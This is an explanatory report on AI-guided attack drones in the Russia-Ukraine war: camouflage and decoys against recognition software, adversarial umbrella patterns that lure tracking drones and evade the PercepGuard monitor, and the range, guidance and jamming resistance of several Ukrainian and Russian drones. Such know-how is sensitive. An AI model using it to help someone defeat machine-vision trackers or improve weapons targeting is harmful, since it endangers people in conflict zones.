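Camouflage can cause the same problem deliberately. By June 2026, some Russian military trucks had bold stripes like the "dazzle" paint on First World War warships (Chapple, *Zebra Trucks*). In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin explains that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the truck pictures the software learned from. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the stripes, and the developers have to retrain it again.

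The zebra stripes on Russian trucks are a defence against recognition software. They do little against a pilot, who can see that the striped object is a truck. Once the pilot has marked it, the stripes probably make it easier for image-tracking software to follow, since few other things nearby look like that. The protection therefore depends on whether a person or software is looking for the truck, and RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote human operators still fly the drones on the battlefield. According to an analyst in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), it also depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the paint hides any of the truck's heat.

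### Misleading a tracker with an umbrella

A printed pattern can also mislead software that only follows an image. Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, used a computer to design patterns that confuse tracking software and had them printed on umbrellas. When someone being followed by a drone opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, the box that the software draws around its target shrinks to a small part of the pattern. The software treats a smaller box as a sign that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

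The distance at which it stops follows from the geometry of the camera:

d = λ × r × d₀

Here d₀ is the starting distance, r is the width of the shrunken box as a fraction of the umbrella's width, and λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. If the umbrella is as wide as the person and the box shrinks to a quarter of the umbrella's width, a drone that starts 12 metres away will approach to 3 metres.

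In the study's most striking result, umbrellas designed to keep working as the drone approached brought it to within half a metre every time on two of the four trackers tested. But the researchers had full access to the trackers when they designed the patterns, and the person and place in the test also appeared in the videos used for the design. For safety and easier measurement, they also had someone carry the drone forward instead of flying it, stopping when the tracker's box returned to its original size.

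The tests on three commercial drones were more realistic, because the drones flew themselves and the researchers had no access to their software. Only one of the umbrellas worked, with a pattern that looked something like a standing person. Each drone made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed into the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
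| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

With only ten flights, eight crashes are consistent with a true crash rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 percent. Still, the umbrella clearly worked on products that anyone can buy.

The researchers also tried adding software that monitors the tracker for anomalies. One program, PercepGuard, checks whether the box moves and changes shape as it would around a pedestrian. It flagged 61 percent of cases with a basic pattern, but only 3 percent after the researchers redesigned the pattern to evade it.

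Drawing an attack drone closer is no defence against it, but the result is still relevant because a printed pattern moved the tracker's box off the person while the confidence score stayed high enough for the drone to act on it. A pattern placed beside a truck might likewise pull an attack drone off the truck, though Xie and colleagues didn't test that, and the software on attack drones may behave differently. Their umbrellas worked well up to about 20 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 0.7 seconds, so a defender would need a much larger pattern to affect the drone early enough in its dive.

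### Do decoys work against the software?

Inflatable tanks and wooden guns are a much older trick, and Russia seems to be using more of them. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with a growing number of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Russian forces have also set up fake positions for mobile fire teams along roads in occupied territory, with dummies in place of soldiers, according to *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (Militarnyi, 2026). *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes these positions as an attempt to distract drones that use machine vision.

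CSIS's 2025 report says in its summary that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage" that can deceive the human eye, but it later calls decoys one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition because they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims can be true, because software doesn't get tired and can pick up small differences that a person would miss, but only if its developers keep retraining it on current examples. CSIS says Ukrainian engineers do this. The first claim describes what well-trained software can do, and the report doesn't support it with a trial against real decoys.

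Accounts from 2026 support the more cautious reading. Édouard Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk, now runs a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial reason to say that they fool software. Yet *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) calls their effect on automated classifiers a proposal, "not an observed result". Maurin expects that a new kind of decoy may work at first but will stop working once developers have trained the software on confirmed examples. Humphreys expects much the same of striped paint. Neither gives figures for how long a new decoy or pattern keeps working. That probably depends on how quickly pictures of it reach the developers and how quickly updated software reaches the front.

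Many decoys only need to fool the pilot who marks the target. Russian troops have put easily visible dummy weapons near real ones that they hide much better, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*. If the pilot marks the dummy, a better tracker makes the drone more likely to hit it. Recognition software would help only if its developers had trained it to tell the dummy from the real launcher, and if it could warn the pilot before the dive began.

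Heat can sometimes give a decoy away. CSIS describes a thermal camera on a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio that can show whether a vehicle has run recently, which can help distinguish real vehicles from inflatable ones. But decoy makers can also fake heat. Российская газета's *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper, describes an operator looking at several apparent targets, only two of which were real. The rest were heat sources, fake radio transmitters, and a dummy made of plywood and tarpaulin.

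The operator in that account could compare the targets before deciding what to attack. A Ukrainian pilot with a working link can do the same, and can break off the attack if a seam down the side shows that the tank is a decoy. After the link fails, only the drone's software can check the target, and a simple image tracker has no way to do so.

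## Which self-guided attack drones has Ukraine fielded?

Ukraine has fielded dozens of self-guided systems, from cheap modules for ordinary FPV drones to complete aircraft that hit trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front. In most of them, a person marks the target and software flies the last stretch. Self-guided drones probably made up only a few percent of Ukraine's attack drones by the end of 2025. In 2026 their most visible effect has been on Russian supply roads far behind the front, largely through the American-made Hornet drone.

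Most of the numbers come from companies that sell the systems. Chivers took the quantities for Underdog, Bumblebee and X-Drone from the companies or their sales material. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *The Fourth Law*, relies heavily on the company of the same name for its account of the TFL-1 module, and Online.UA's *A company from Ukraine presented AI for controlling combat drones* repeats the developers' claims about the ZIR module. The Hornet count in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, comes from one unnamed defence source who spoke to the publisher Janes. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, took many of the drone's technical details from Russian studies of wreckage.

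| System | First known combat use | Distance it guides itself to a target | Quantity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog, a module | By summer 2025 | 400 m at first, 2,000 m by summer 2025 | Over 50,000 by the end of 2025 | Chivers |
| TFL-1, a module | By July 2025 | Last 500 m, or up to 1,000 m on the maker's own drone | Unpublished; over 30 military formations use it | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
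| ZIR, a module | Unclear; unveiled November 2024 | About 1,000 m | Unpublished | Online.UA |
| Bumblebee, a quadcopter | December 2024 | Unpublished | Over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, thousands more since | Chivers |
| Hornet, a fixed-wing drone | Spring 2025 | Last 300–500 m | Over 10,000 used in three months of 2026 | Shumlianskyi; Rozouvan |
| X-Drone, software for other makers' drones | By 2025 | Unpublished | Over 30,000 drones by late 2025 | Chivers |

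### Modules for ordinary FPV drones

An add-on module is a small computer, sometimes with its own camera, that connects to the drone's flight controller.

Nazar Bigun, a physicist, had run a volunteer workshop that made 200 FPV drones a month. Pilots told him and other developers that Russian defences were lowering their success rates, and in 2024 he co-founded NORDA Dynamics to work on the problem. Its Underdog module could at first guide a drone over the last 400 metres, which takes about 14 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. A later version guides it over the last 2,000 metres, which takes 72 seconds at the same speed. The pilot can hand over control well before the jamming gets bad, but a truck has more than a minute to turn off the road or disappear behind a building. NORDA's list of early hits includes artillery pieces, trucks, mobile radars and a tank, but it doesn't show how often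 the module fails.

The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1, was founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who previously ran a company that made cameras for watching pets. Besides its target lock, TFL-1 has a cruise mode for drones that lose their signal on the way. The drone stays on course until the pilot regains control, which may be enough to carry it through a narrow belt of jamming. Cruise mode is milder than a continue-the-mission default because the drone keeps flying but doesn't attack anything.

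The TFL-1 module costs $50 to $100, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays Le Monde reporting from about November 2025. That is 10 to 20 percent of the $500 or so that Jajcay's team spent on materials for one sortie. About 20 brigades were using TFL-1 at the time. More recently, Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI* reported that over 50 units were using the company's technology. But a unit can count as a user with few modules. One ordered 30 after its first trials, and the Nemesis brigade bought 100.

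Manufacturers have begun to build the guidance into their drones, which is a better sign of growth. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, started mass production of a drone with TFL-1 already installed in September 2025. Ukrainian Armor offers the UB60D, an FPV drone with a targeting module. In EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, Azhnyuk says the shortage of optical fibre is pushing manufacturers and units towards self-guided drones. Azhnyuk sells self-guidance technology, but fibre prices support the claim.

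Soldiers' accounts of TFL-1 vary. One unit's first ten drones all hit, while a pilot in the Nemesis brigade said that only about half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. An engineer called Tony told Le Monde that reliable AI targeting was "extremely difficult", especially when a drone without advanced optics has to recognise soldiers on foot. A soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) was much more positive about AI targeting in general, because it can spot a target from a kilometre away and draw a box around it before the pilot has seen it.

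ZIR automates more of the attack by searching the picture for targets at 150 to 800 metres, depending on their type. Its developer says it can follow vehicles moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, track several targets at once and choose which to attack first. That choice would be machine selection if no pilot had to approve it. There is little evidence to check these claims against. Diakonov (2024), in *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets*, took them from an interview the developer gave to the news outlet Militarnyi.

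### Eric Schmidt's Bumblebee

Schmidt's venture has operated as White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat, and is now called Perennial Autonomy. Its Bumblebee came as a complete drone, so soldiers only had to add an explosive charge instead of spending hours making parts from different suppliers work together. A captain in the Khartia brigade called it one of the only drones in Ukraine that is "ready out of the box", and credited its software more than its hardware.

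The company's engineers were on call during the first combat trials, near Kupiansk in December 2024. Developers studied flight data and released software updates for crews to download. The targets became harder as the software improved. An early Bumblebee hit the entrance to a root cellar where Russian soldiers were sheltering. In January 2025 one stopped a moving supply truck, and in April two attacked a moving armoured vehicle that had a jammer and was covered in anti-drone protection. The vehicle kept going after the first hit, but the second immobilized it.

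The April attack is stronger evidence than NORDA's demonstration in a field, because the vehicle was moving and its crew was trying to stop the drones. But the test pilot who described the attack had helped to develop the weapon, and nobody has published the results of all the trials.

Crews can also fly a Bumblebee over the internet, with only a launch team near the front. When Schmidt visited Kyiv in summer 2025, a Khartia crew there hit a Russian military van roughly 300 miles (480 kilometres) away. Remote piloting protects pilots from units such as Rubicon, which terminal guidance alone cannot do, but the drone still needs a ground station within radio range.

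Serhii, a Bumblebee pilot and Khartia's chief technical consultant, had tested 15 self-guided attack drones from different makers and thought the Bumblebee was the best. Bumblebees were too valuable for routine work, so Khartia mostly kept them for hunting artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines and for carrying relays that extended other drones' range. In one attack on a howitzer under a log roof, a Bumblebee set fire to the camouflage netting and another broke through the roof. An ordinary piloted FPV drone then flew inside, which took the most careful steering, and a last Bumblebee scattered ten small mines around the site.

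The Bumblebee also had weaknesses. The version used in 2025 had no night cameras, so crews could fly it only by day. A Russian analyst who studied the drone judged its weatherproofing inadequate. At first it needed a professional pilot, but Serhii said a beginner could fly it after the updates. A version with night optics and a stronger airframe was in development at the end of 2025.

The captain who praised the Bumblebee also called AI-enhanced weapons brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both views can be true because a skilled pilot with a clear signal can hit a gap in a roof, but jammers disrupt that signal and most crews don't have enough skilled pilots. Industry figures who spoke to Reuters in November 2025 also said the software often still needed work, according to Hunder.

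### X-Drone and foreign suppliers

X-Drone supplies software for other makers' aircraft, and how much the software does depends on the mission. Andrii, a pilot of medium-range drones, flew more than 100 missions with it in 2025. After reconnaissance had found a valuable target, he flew to the area and passed control to the software for the attack. On one flight that autumn, the drone struck a mobile air-defence system. On long-range missions, the software looks for the target itself. X-Drone's founder said that a drone could previously fly 500 kilometres and waste the mission by missing slightly, but that drones with software trained on oil tanks now hit them.

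The figure of 30,000 drones covers all of these uses, so it doesn't show how many can find a target without a pilot. The figure comes from the founder, whom Chivers does not name for security reasons.

Besides Schmidt's company, foreign companies developing products at the front in Ukraine include Germany's Helsing and the software company Auterion, according to *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* (Macaulay, 2025), which gives no delivery figures for either.

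### How many of Ukraine's drones guide themselves?

Ukrainian developers were working on target lock well before it reached the front in quantity. The company Twist Robotics tested its software before the summer of 2023, according to Axe's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026). In early 2024 the volunteer fundraiser Serhii Sternenko showed a video of an FPV drone that locked on to a tank, lost contact seconds later and still hit the tank, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

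Kateryna Bondar counted 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million that the Ukrainian government put on contract in 2024, in a report for CSIS that Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* summarizes. That is 0.5 percent, but she included only drones that definitely had such guidance and warned that the real total might be much higher. It probably was, since NORDA alone had sold over 15,000 copies of its targeting software by that autumn, although crews may not have installed them all. Even five times Bondar's count would be only 2.5 percent of the drones on contract.

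Bondar also estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, though this was an outsider's estimate, not an official target. According to *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025), Ukraine's forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, so half would have been 1.5 million.

Ukraine almost certainly fell far short of its target of half. The government hasn't published the share it achieved, but somewhere between 3 and 10 percent seems more likely. Underdog and X-Drone together account for a little over 80,000, or about 2.7 percent of 3 million, and some of those date from 2024 or went on larger aircraft. More than 100 other companies were working on drones with machine vision, but they would have had to deliver about 1.4 million to reach half. Hunder found at the end of November that Ukraine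 had installed some systems in "thousands" of drones. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* noted that in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War still thought neither side was fielding AI drones at scale. Chivers wrote in December that piloted drones were "far more abundant".

The share in 2026 is harder to estimate because the total has grown so fast. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky gave that annual figure in July. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The supply of guidance systems would have had to grow nearly fourfold to keep the share the same.

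Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most frontline drones would have this kind of guidance within six to nine months, by June 2026 at the latest. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, said in August 2026 that a considerable part of the country's modern drones had target lock. This is a much weaker claim than "most", and Zhluktenko gave no number.

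The spread of fibre-optic drones also limits the possible share of radio drones with target lock in some units. If 70 percent of the National Guard's drones were controlled by fibre-optic cable by September 2026, no more than 30 percent could have been radio drones with target lock. Across all Ukrainian forces, the share is therefore probably higher now than in 2025 but still a minority. In autumn 2025, Fedorov said he aimed to put machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones.

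### From the front line to the supply roads

Hornets are a tiny part of the total. Ukraine used 10,000 of them in three months, or about 110 a day, whereas production of 10 million drones a year works out to around 27,000 a day. Hornets matter because they hit targets far behind the front. Zelensky said that strikes more than 20 kilometres behind the front quadrupled between February and April 2026, according to the France 24 Observers' *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

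The Hornet has a foam body, two cameras, a wingspan of about two metres and a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. It costs about $6,000, roughly 12 times as much as the materials for an FPV sortie. Okunev (2026) explains in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* that Ukraine already had middle-strike drones of its own, but they were scarce and more expensive, and a single launch could take days of planning. A crew could launch Hornets one after another all day.

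Soldiers had to modify it first. An officer from the First Azov Corps told Altman that the standard model reached at most 50 kilometres (*Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, 2026). The corps altered the engine and added other communications, including Starlink terminals. It tested the result in early winter, began using it in combat in January or February 2026, and by June could reach 250 kilometres with it. The company's pamphlet had advertised more than 90 miles (145 kilometres) a year earlier. The gap between that range and the officer's 50 kilometres may be partly due to communications, since an aircraft can often fly further than its radio can reach.

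The Azov officer gave two reasons for attacking so far behind the front. First, supplies travel in larger loads there. Near the front, a soldier may carry them in a backpack, but further back they move by car, then truck, then long-haul lorry, and finally train. Destroying a car near the front might deprive the Russians of 40 litres of fuel, while a tanker holds several tonnes. Second, the defences are thinner because Russia has more ground to protect. Along the same stretch of front, a belt 300 kilometres deep has six times the area of one 50 kilometres deep.

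For an attack, commanders divide a road into sections and assign one to each unit. Intelligence officers tell the crews which vehicles and cargoes to look for first. The drones patrol the road, often at about 200 metres, and the software points out possible targets. Okunev watched an Omega special forces crew work near Pokrovsk. When the crew found a military vehicle, the operator gave a "confirm" command and put the cursor on it, and the drone locked on and dived by itself. The Azov officer said the whole process could run without a person, but the corps left the decision to the operator.

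At its top diving speed of 200 kilometres an hour, the Hornet covers the last 300 to 500 metres in five to nine seconds, and this is when it is most likely to lose contact. Some vehicles have jammers, and Zhluktenko said the Starlink connection can drop out during a steep dive or sharp turn even without jamming. Autonomous guidance also lets a unit fly several drones at once. Rozouvan's source said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, though this doesn't show how common self-guided attacks are across the front.

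Jamming is a smaller problem on these roads than it was for Jajcay's team. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about 10 percent of Russia's efforts to stop drones. The share may be low partly because jamming no longer works well against drones like the Hornet. Even a drone unaffected by jamming still had to get past nets hung far behind the front, people with shotguns posted every 50 metres along critical roads, and interceptor drones.

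The campaign hurt Russian supply. The Azov officer described severe fuel shortages in Crimea, and Alexander Kharchenko, a Russian military blogger, admitted that "logistics is seriously disrupted". Nine of the 13 strike videos that France 24 examined showed attacks more than 80 kilometres behind the front, though Ukrainian units choose which videos to publish.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the software. The deputy drone commander of Omega's 1st Detachment, call sign Chicago, said the unit hit as many targets in a day as it once had in a week. Chicago credited the Hornet's automation, low price and steady supply, but also better tactics, more experienced crews, quicker decisions and closer work with intelligence. Some middle-strike drones also dropped mines on roads in occupied southern Ukraine, which led to travel restrictions on part of the R-280 highway in May 2026, according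 to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

Shumlianskyi cites reports that some Hornets also missed because the software didn't allow for small obstacles, or because the drone couldn't turn as sharply in an automatic dive. The Hornet at first had only daytime cameras, but Russian reports mention attacks at dusk and, from early spring 2026, an experimental thermal camera.

Rozouvan's source said the 10,000 drones went to targets inside Russia, while most other accounts place the Hornet over occupied Ukraine. The count may cover both. Ten thousand drones in three months is about 3,300 a month, fewer than the more than 6,000 a month the company planned to produce, according to the pamphlet from early 2025.

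Ukraine's drone makers have mixed feelings about this success. Taras Chmut, who heads the Come Back Alive foundation and sits on the procurement agency's supervisory board, warned that mass imports of cheap Hornets could end Ukrainian development of middle-strike drones. Industry sources told Okunev that donors and buyers had already turned their attention away from domestic companies.

### Interceptors

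The same technique works against other drones. Ukraine uses interceptors to bring down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Perennial Autonomy makes an interceptor called Merops, for which Fedorov claimed a hit rate of up to 95 percent. The Ukrainian company F-Drones makes the Litavr, which has included terminal guidance as standard since March 2026 and costs 83,000 hryvnias, or about $1,900.

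The Litavr's software highlights a target at up to two kilometres in good weather, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026). After the operator checks the picture and presses a button marked "Intercept", the drone flies to the target by itself. The pilot can still control its thrust and detonate it.

The software can find a Shahed against the sky fairly easily. Azhnyuk says the main difficulty is controlling the interceptor, which has to hit a fast object moving in three dimensions, often in strong wind and in the turbulence behind the Shahed. If the interceptor locks on to the wrong object, the most likely loss is a friendly drone, since its intended targets have no crew.

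## Which has Russia fielded?

Russia seems to have used target lock in combat before Ukraine did, on the Lancet attack drone in 2023, but the lock was unreliable. Its best-documented advance since then is in navigation. Some long-range Geran drones now steer by matching the ground below them to stored pictures, a method that radio jamming can't disrupt. Ukrainian officials also say that two smaller drones, the V2U and a version of the Molniya, find their own targets. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainians who have taken apart crashed drones, and there are only a few Russian sources to check it against.

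### From the Lancet to the V2U

The Institute for the Study of War dates the Lancet-3's first use of machine vision to mid or late 2023. An operator still had to choose the target. In February 2024 Fedorov said Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces showed drones with machine vision the next month.

By then the Lancet's target lock was already having problems. In January 2024 one Lancet swerved into a pile of debris, one of several glitches reported that winter. Combat footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers but never attacking a camouflaged target, though Russian units had good reason to publish such a hit. In February 2024 Western experts questioned whether the drone could reliably recognize objects at all.

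It is unclear whether Russia withdrew the lock or improved it. The Lancet stayed in use. By October 2026 some Lancets could navigate by terrain images, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, quoted in NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. That would help a Lancet reach the right area, but it wouldn't stop the lock from sliding off a vehicle.

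Russian developers also gave a smaller drone, the Tyuvik, a target lock. They first showed it in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. The developers, who had a product to promote, say that an operator chooses the target and the drone can complete the strike by itself if jamming cuts its link.

The V2U may go further. Ukrainian intelligence says its key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). At the time of that report, Russia was using the drone on the Sumy front. It had probably been in service since February 2025, with a marked increase in use from May, according to SMG Conferences' *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on Nvidia, Sony, Intel components*.

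The V2U has a wingspan of 1.2 metres, carries up to 3.5 kilograms and cruises at 60 kilometres an hour for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a swarm of six Russian drones with wings painted different colours so they could recognize one another. The Institute for the Study of War, which relayed the account, didn't name the model, but the warhead size, Nvidia computer and laser rangefinder all fit the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month, in test groups of two to six, and no operator had to approve the strike. That is a large number for a test but a tiny share of the drones Russia was using.

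Sources disagree about whether anyone can control a V2U in flight. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found no parts for operator control, and concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous weapon. But Militarnyi, also drawing on Ukrainian intelligence, describes a two-way link over the mobile phone network. Where there was phone coverage, an operator could have used that link to watch the video and steer.

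Both accounts may be right, but about different drones. Russia could have removed the modem from later V2Us, or fitted it only to some. Even the drones with a modem would have needed a way to continue without a connection, because phone coverage near the front is patchy.

The V2U's electronics are better evidence of what it could do than of what it has done. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the camera and computer together could navigate by preloaded images, and could find targets if the developers had trained the software well, which nobody can judge from the hardware.

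### A Molniya without a control antenna

The Molniya is a fixed-wing attack drone that a pilot normally flies through its camera. In July 2026 Beskrestnov described one that had hit a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board, and no visible control antenna. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that arrangement had previously appeared only on the V2U. Beskrestnov thought Russia was using the V2U "to train its neural network". If he was right, Russia used the V2U partly to test the software and has now moved it to a more common drone.

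The new version may be slightly older than those reports. According to a caption in Militarnyi's *Russia Already Has Six Versions of the Molniya Drones* (2026), an AI-equipped Molniya was shot down over Zaporizhzhia in June.

A drone with no radio has no link to jam, but nobody can steer it or call it off after launch. It also doesn't set off the detectors that soldiers and drivers carry to pick up drones' transmissions. According to the Ukrainian outlet Ділова столиця, Beskrestnov said on 3 July that Russia had begun using these Molniyas en masse at Zaporizhzhia and that a detector "no longer saves" people.

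TechRadar noted in July that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip the drone used. In August, Ukrainian investigators reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage from a July strike in Zaporizhzhia that killed three people. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the code was still readable. Readable code is much better evidence than a missing antenna, which could have been hidden or torn off, but this evidence too comes from Ukrainian investigators.

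In December 2026, Ukrainian intelligence published a list of six Molniya versions: two attack versions, a reconnaissance version, an interceptor, a four-engined version and a petrol-engined one. None is a separate autonomous model, so the camera and computer were probably added to an existing airframe, much as Underdog is on Ukrainian drones. That would let Russia convert more Molniyas without setting up a new production line, as long as it could get the computers.

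### How Geran drones find their way

Geran is Russia's name for the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now builds and modifies itself. The basic model uses satellite navigation to fly to coordinates set before launch, with inertial sensors as a backup. Newer versions differ in how they navigate, whether an operator can see through their cameras, and what they do at the end:

| Version | Navigation | Link to an operator | End of the flight |
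|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Geran-2 | Satellite and inertial | None needed | Flies to preset coordinates |
| Geran with an air-to-air missile | Satellite and inertial, with a jam-resistant receiver | Live video and commands | Operator directs the missile attack |
| Geran-2 "MS001" | Includes a thermal camera and an Nvidia computer | Radio modem | Chooses a target, according to a Ukrainian general |
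| Upgraded Geran-4 | Terrain images, satellite and inertial | Unclear | Flies to a preset target |
| Geran-5 K5 | Probably terrain images, satellite and inertial | Probably a modem, as on the standard Geran-5 | Flies to a preset target |

The terrain-matching system, Susanin, compares the view from a downward-facing camera with pictures of the route that the crew loads before launch. Beskrestnov says ordinary Google images are enough for basic orientation. The Vermeer module on Ukraine's long-range drones works in much the same way but uses three-dimensional maps.

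American Tomahawk cruise missiles already did this in the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does it with a computer that weighs about 20 kilograms and has a processor running at about 25 megahertz, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group, and the news site AIN. A credit-card-sized computer such as a Raspberry Pi 4 runs at least 60 times as fast and is enough for a system like Susanin. A Kh-101 costs an estimated $2.4 million and a Geran with Susanin about $50,000, according to Matthew Loh of Business Insider (October 2026).

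Susanin is a navigation system and doesn't provide terminal guidance in the sense of following an object. Kyrylo Liukov, who heads the drone department at a Ukrainian charity that raises money for the military, told Loh that it suits planned strikes on fixed targets but can't help a drone find a moving armoured vehicle. The drone must also fly at a suitable height and speed, and cloud, rain or fog can block the camera's view.

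The evidence is stronger for the Geran-4 than for the Geran-5 K5. Ukrainian intelligence listed Susanin as a Geran-4 component on 5 October 2026, and NV reports that the agency also described a similar system on the K5. But Linnemann (2026) points out in *Geran-5 K5* that the agency's public parts list for the Geran-5 didn't include such a system.

Linnemann also found a Russian source that predates the Ukrainian reports. On 23 September, Andrei Filatov, a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT, told the news site Gazeta.Ru that a system called Susanin let Gerans navigate by the landscape beneath them. Filatov didn't specify a version, but his statement is the best Russian confirmation of any of these systems. In August, the Russian newspaper Izvestia had also described a camera navigation system for drones that works under jamming and is based on 2024 technology.

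Other Gerans have a live link to a human operator. One version carries an old Soviet air-to-air missile and has two cameras and a Chinese modem that sends video to the operator and receives commands, according to Euromaidan Press' *Soviet R-30 missiles, US electronics, Chinese mesh modems*. The modems form a mesh network, in which each can pass on signals for the others. A group of drones or hidden relays can therefore extend the link deep into Ukraine, though jamming can still break it.

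The main claim that a Geran finds its own target is about the MS001. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov says that it identifies targets, "selects the highest-value one" and adjusts its course to attack. A thermal camera and the Jetson Orin computer could support some of this. But a radio modem would also let an operator choose the target from the video, and nobody has published a test that shows whether the drone or an operator chose the target in a real attack.

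A Geran may be able to hit a mobile target without tracking it if the target is standing still. In Euromaidan Press' *Geran drones*, Axe reports that a $50 computer flew a Geran-4 into a Ukrainian grain ship despite jamming. Coordinates and terrain matching could have been enough if the ship was moored, but to hit a moving ship the drone would have needed an operator or software that could follow it.

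### What jamming can and can't stop over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026, Russian drones attacked Kyiv throughout the day, killing at least nine people and injuring 49. They struck the historic centre near the National Opera and damaged the German embassy. Beskrestnov wrote that two electronic warfare "domes" covered the capital. One stopped drones from navigating by GPS, and the other blocked radio-controlled ones. Drones with autonomous guidance were still getting through and hitting the city practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

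Beskrestnov inferred that the drones must have been guiding themselves because they still hit the city when Ukraine blocked both signals. He may be right, since jamming doesn't affect Susanin, but there are other possible explanations. A drone that has lost its satellite signal may still hit a building when it comes down in a large city. Some of Russia's jam-resistant satellite receivers may also have worked. In October, Beskrestnov had said that Russia could be using mesh relays hidden in Kyiv to steer drones in real time.

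The apparent randomness is also odd if the drones were using Susanin, which is meant to bring a drone to a chosen point. Cloud could have disrupted the image matching. Strikes might also look random from the ground if the drones used recognition software and attacked whatever resembled its training pictures. Only the wreckage could show which of these happened, and how often.

If jamming doesn't work, Ukraine has to shoot the drones down. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 have jet engines and fly at 450 kilometres an hour or more, too fast for ordinary interceptor drones. The missiles that can catch them are expensive and scarce, and Ukraine also needs them to stop cruise and ballistic missiles.

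Liukov suggests blinding the camera. In October, a presidential adviser warned that Ukraine may have to consider turning off lights, starting with those on roads and highways, if camera-guided drones attack en masse at night (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*). A camera can match the pattern of lit roads in the dark. A blackout would not affect navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which Russia is also studying.

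### Wreckage, patents and leaked letters

The most independent evidence, though also the most limited, comes from Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons. Chivers reports that the firm has examined downed Russian drones and found that Russia is adopting AI-enhanced weapons. This supports the general claim but doesn't show how many such drones Russia has or whether any chose a target.

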